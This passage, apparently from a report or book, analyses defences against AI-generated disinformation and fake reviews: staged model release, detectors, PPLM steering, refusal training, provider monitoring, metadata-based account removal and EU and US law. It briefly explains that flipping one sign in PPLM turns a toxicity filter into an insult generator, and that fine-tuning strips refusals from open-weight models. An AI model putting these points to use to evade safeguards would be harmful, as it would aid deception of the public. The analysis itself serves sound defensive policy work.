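This evidence reveals little about the most capable users. Governments don't plan operations on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The researchers expected the delay to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills.

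The delay was also shorter in practice than nine months. In August 2019, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done, so anyone who wanted a model like the full GPT-2 had to wait about six months. A student at the Technical University of Munich had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. By November, Solaiman and colleagues considered secrecy pointless, since motivated people could reproduce the work.

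A leak can end a staged release even sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer first offered only as an online service. Its parameters leaked 12 days later.

A staged release also lets the developer choose who tests the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access. The board would improve testing but could not prevent others from building the same model.

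### Salesforce releases CTRL at once

In September 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest GPT-2, Salesforce published every trained version of CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. Keskar and colleagues argued that science depends on openness and on others being able to repeat the work. They also cited historical evidence that researchers' voluntary moratoriums are a poor way to govern technologies with many uses.

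Before releasing the language model CTRL, its developers had the plan reviewed by experts at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The developers also imagined ways people might misuse CTRL. They deliberately considered what was possible without estimating how likely it was, because formal risk assessments had failed to foresee the most profound effects of earlier inventions.

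The download page included a code of conduct and some of the questions the team had discussed. The team asked users to document what they built and to email Salesforce about how they were using the model. Keskar and colleagues acknowledged that the code had no legal force but hoped it would make users think.

A developer can learn about unintended harms from users' emails. For example, a company might report that its CTRL-based writing tool insults some of its customers. The developer is unlikely to learn about a covert campaign this way, because the people running it have good reason not to write. Even if Salesforce had learned of one, it could not have recalled the copies of CTRL that people had already downloaded.

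The Grover team had also argued for releasing its model, because the model was the best detector of its own text. But Solaiman and colleagues found that a GPT-2 detector built on RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, was more accurate than one built on a GPT-2 of the same size. The RoBERTa detector needed only samples of GPT-2's output, which a developer can publish while keeping the model private.

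However, published samples come from the unmodified model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors dropped to 76 per cent. Defenders who want samples from a fine-tuned model have to fine-tune it themselves, so they need a copy. The argument for release is therefore stronger for models that attackers can already modify than for models that nobody outside the company has.

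### What open-weight models changed

OpenAI had previously delayed downloads, but it did not offer GPT-3 for download at all. According to a press article on CSET's website, selected partners used the model through an online interface, while OpenAI and Microsoft kept the parameters. The same article reports that Huawei had presented a 200-billion-parameter model and that an international group of researchers wanted to recreate GPT-3.

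Capable open-weight models are now common, so a company that withholds a new model denies a campaign only what that model does better than the best one available for download. That advantage may matter a great deal for difficult work, such as writing software to manage a thousand accounts, but it matters much less for giving a news story a political slant, which Llama 3 did well enough for CopyCop.

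Salesforce's approach has also become harder to use. Other people can alter an open-weight model and publish their own version, and the original developer has no direct contact with the people who use that version. CopyCop uses a version of Llama 3 that was altered this way. A request from Meta for feedback would have been unlikely to reach CopyCop's operators, let alone change what they did.

A ban on downloading models would sacrifice the benefits of openness. Researchers used freely available models for much of the work on steering and detection, and many people who run such models have ordinary reasons, such as keeping private documents off a company's servers. But a developer can't take back a model after releasing it, while one who waits can still release it later.

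### PPLM in reverse

Methods that steer text towards an attribute can also steer it away from that attribute. Dathathri and colleagues showed this with toxic language. They trained a one-layer classifier on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, then used it as PPLM's attribute model with the direction reversed.

They tested PPLM on ten adversarial triggers, strings of seemingly random words that another team's program had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. They also tried three ordinary prompts, each the name of an ethnic or religious group. GPT-2 wrote 50 passages per prompt with PPLM and 50 without, and four volunteers labelled them.

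| Prompts | Toxic without PPLM | Toxic with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |
| Three ordinary prompts | 15 of 150 (10%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |

The effect on the triggers is far too large to be due to chance. On ordinary prompts, none of the three differences was statistically significant, and one group's count rose from four to five. The protection therefore worked well against a deliberate attack, but the test was too small to show whether it helped in normal use.

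The same classifier can steer in either direction because "toxic" and "not toxic" are two sides of one estimate. If p is the probability that a text is toxic, the probability that it is not is 1 − p, and the gradients of their logarithms are related by

∇ log(1 − p) = −(p / (1 − p)) · ∇ log p

The minus sign means the two gradients point in opposite directions. The fraction affects only their length, and with the settings used here, PPLM rescales each step to a fixed length. Someone who has the classifier and runs the model can therefore turn a filter for insults into a generator of insults by changing one sign.

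A toxicity classifier would not stop a false complaint about a restaurant's kitchen if it was politely worded.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers now build much of this protection into the model during training, by rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones helpfully. Suppose a model would comply with 98 out of 100 requests for fake restaurant reviews, and the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for complying by 6β, where β is the penalty weight in the reinforcement learning formula given earlier. Under that formula, training ideally multiplies the odds of a refusal by e⁶, or about 403. The odds rise from 2:98 to about 8:1, so the model refuses 89 per cent of such requests.

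Unlike PPLM's classifier, this training can take account of the request as well as the output. That helps when an operator openly asks for reviews from fifty invented diners, but not when the request looks honest. A customer who wants help describing a bad meal and a chain that is faking one can type the same sentence, so the model can't refuse the chain without also refusing the customer. Similarly, in politics, a disinformation campaign can ask for the same one-sided articles that a legitimate party or newspaper columnist might.

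Refusals are a weak defence for open-weight models because users can remove them by fine-tuning, though they may still deter people who lack the skill or patience.

European law now recognises refusal training as a safeguard, but for a different kind of content. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Its preamble lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection among the measures providers could take. Under the preamble, providers should also anticipate ways around these safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". Retraining a model would probably count as such a modification, so even this strict rule allows for the fact that a developer can't prevent everything users do with a downloaded copy.

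### Watching how people use a model

A company that hosts a model can look for patterns across requests. An account that requests fifty tweets at a time praising a minister, each in the voice of a different citizen, is much easier to recognise as part of a campaign than one that requests a single tweet. The company can ban the account, tell platforms what it found and sometimes stop the operation before it publishes anything, as Anthropic did with some of the cases described earlier.

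A ban interrupts an operation but seldom ends it, because operators can open another account, switch to a rival company or download a model. Bans are more effective when companies share what they know, since an operator then has to hide from all of them at once. This kind of monitoring also reduces other users' privacy. To find a few covert campaigns, a company has to analyse the requests of many honest users, some of whom discuss their health or work in confidence.

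### Acting on accounts instead of texts

Social media platforms can act against a campaign without deciding whether people or machines wrote its posts. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues compared public statements by Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter and found that all four companies emphasised metadata. This is the information that surrounds a post, such as how long someone took to write it, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Platforms already used metadata against campaigns written by people, and a better language model does not change it.

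Suppose that 50 accounts have reviewed the same restaurant, and that the site's accounts were created at an even rate over the past year. Each of the 50 should share its creation date with an average of 49/365, or about 0.13, of an account among the other reviewers. If one shares its date with 20 others, the platform has good reason to investigate, however natural the reviews sound. The accounts could still be genuine, for example if a group of students joined the site together on a school trip.

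Text can add to this evidence when a platform looks at a whole network. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed most texts from fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 but almost never mislabelled human writing. They concluded that flags on even 1 or 2 per cent of a network's posts would justify suspicion. For example, if a detector flags 2 per cent of machine-written posts and 0.1 per cent of human ones, 500 posts should produce about ten flags if a machine wrote them and an average of 0.5 if people did. Human posts would be extremely unlikely to produce ten flags, provided the detector's errors are independent. The errors may not be independent if, say, all the writers are using a foreign language.

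Removing accounts also forces operators to pay for new ones, an expense that language models don't reduce. In Musser's cost model, a human-written post costs 44 cents and a machine-written one about 14 cents when three quarters of the drafts are usable. An account priced at $2, a figure invented for illustration, would cost the same whether a person or a model wrote its posts.

| Posts before removal | Account cost per post | Total, human writer | Total, language model |
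|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 cents | 64 cents | 34 cents |
| 5 | 40 cents | 84 cents | 54 cents |
| 4 | 50 cents | 94 cents | 64 cents |

If a platform removes accounts after four posts instead of ten, a campaign that uses a language model pays as much per post as a campaign with human writers paid when accounts lasted ten posts. This cancels the saving from using the model, and the platform does not need to identify machine-written text to do it.

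Operators can respond by making accounts behave less alike, for instance by varying when they post and leaving them idle for months. This makes the network harder to find but also slower and more expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues did not think metadata was a complete solution, and they suspected the wider problem might be unsolvable.

Platforms also have little to act on when a campaign reaches its audience elsewhere. "Bogus Bylines" got its articles into real publications, and "Dark Clark" recruited researchers who did not know whom they were working for. In such cases an editor is better placed to intervene than a social network. A video call with an unknown contributor or a check with a supposed former employer may expose an invented journalist, even one who writes flawless English.

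### The European Union's duties to mark and disclose

The European Union's AI Act is the main attempt to require by law that machine-written text be recognisable. Three of the duties in its Article 50 affect text. The article distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and then offer it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

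| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let people know they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing; changes that don't substantially alter the user's input | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that a text informing the public on a matter of public interest is AI-generated | Deployer | A person has reviewed it or it is under editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

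All three duties also have exceptions for law enforcement. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*, the Digital Omnibus gave only one extension under Article 50, even though it is often described as a general delay to the AI Act. The extension allowed four extra months for marking text from existing systems. It ended on 2 December 2026, so all three duties now apply in full.

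The marking duty covers a model's output on any subject. Providers must use a method that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. This is hard for text because watermarks seldom survive rewording, but the European Commission notes that the law takes into account cost, the state of the art and the limitations of each type of content. A company can sign a voluntary code of practice or show that its own method is equally adequate. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

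The disclosure duty is narrower because it applies to text on subjects of public interest. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists politics, justice, public health and consumer safety among these subjects. A generated article about rats in a town's restaurants might therefore need a label, but a generated complaint about cold soup probably would not.

The exception for human review is reasonable for newspapers, whose editors are responsible for what they print. The review must be substantive, and an editor who lets an AI system make material changes after approving a text loses the exception. But the exception depends on who takes responsibility for the text, not on whether it is true, so a propaganda site that employs an editor to read every false story could argue that it needs no labels. A site with an invented editor would have a much weaker case, but the authorities would first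 have to discover that the editor does not exist.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the duties apply to more complicated cases. The Commission approved their content on 20 July and planned to adopt them formally once the translations were ready. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

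Under the guidelines, a company that hires an advertising agency is not a deployer if it has no say in how the agency uses AI. The restaurant chain could therefore avoid the disclosure duty by leaving the writing to an agency, which would become the deployer. Social media platforms that only host other people's texts are not deployers either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve any marks.

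The EU duties also apply to a foreign organisation if it intends its generated text to reach people in the EU, and publishing on the open internet can be enough. A company that retrains an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, with its own duty to mark the output. An operator who adapts an open-weight model could therefore be legally required to add a mark that would expose the operation, but few operators who want to deceive readers will add it.

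National market surveillance authorities are responsible for most enforcement, and the Commission's AI Office oversees some systems, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. These regulators can realistically put pressure on a company that sells its services in Europe, but they have little power over an office in Moscow with its own server.

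### Laws that do not depend on who wrote the text

Other laws apply to deception or its spread, whether a person or a program did the writing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those to elections and public debate. They must also take measures to reduce these risks and submit to independent audits. Under the Digital Omnibus, these duties are also the starting point for assessing AI systems built into such platforms. The Digital Services Act gives platforms a reason to look for coordinated accounts even when nobody can prove that a model wrote the posts. It leaves them considerable freedom to choose their methods, so its effect depends on how closely the auditors and the Commission examine the results.

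In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews by customers who do not exist, and from buying such reviews if they knew or should have known that they were fake. The restaurant chain would break the rule by knowingly paying for reviews from invented diners, even if an agency wrote them. However, the rule covers commerce, and a similar ban on false political claims would face much stronger free-speech objections.

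### Which measures reach an operator with its own model?

An operator who moves from a hosted service to a downloaded model escapes some measures completely and others only in practice.

| Measure | What it acts on | Operator using a hosted model | Operator running its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged or restricted release | Access to the newest models | Delays access | Little effect if an older open model is good enough |
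| Code of conduct | Users' willingness to cooperate | Little effect alone, but a company can enforce its terms | Little effect |
| Refusal training | Requests | Blocks some | The operator can remove it or choose another model |
| Monitoring and bans by developers | Customers' accounts | Interrupts operations | No effect |
| Duty to mark text | A model's output | Works if the mark survives editing | Applies in law, but the operator can leave out the mark |
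| Duty to disclose | Published text | Relies on the publisher's honesty | Relies on the publisher's honesty |
| Removal of coordinated accounts | Distribution | Works where the campaign needs fake accounts | Works equally well |
| Bans on fake reviews | Deceptive business conduct | Works if authorities can identify and reach the business | Works equally well |

Measures near the end of the chain remain the most effective because a campaign has to reach readers whichever model it uses. The first four can still be worthwhile because running one's own model takes some skill and equipment, and many operators, though perhaps not the most skilled, continue to use hosted services.

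Governments can also sanction an organisation, as the US Treasury did with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Sanctions can block payments to contractors and suppliers abroad, which a group may need even when it runs its own model. But investigators must first work out who is behind an operation, which usually takes far longer than removing its accounts.
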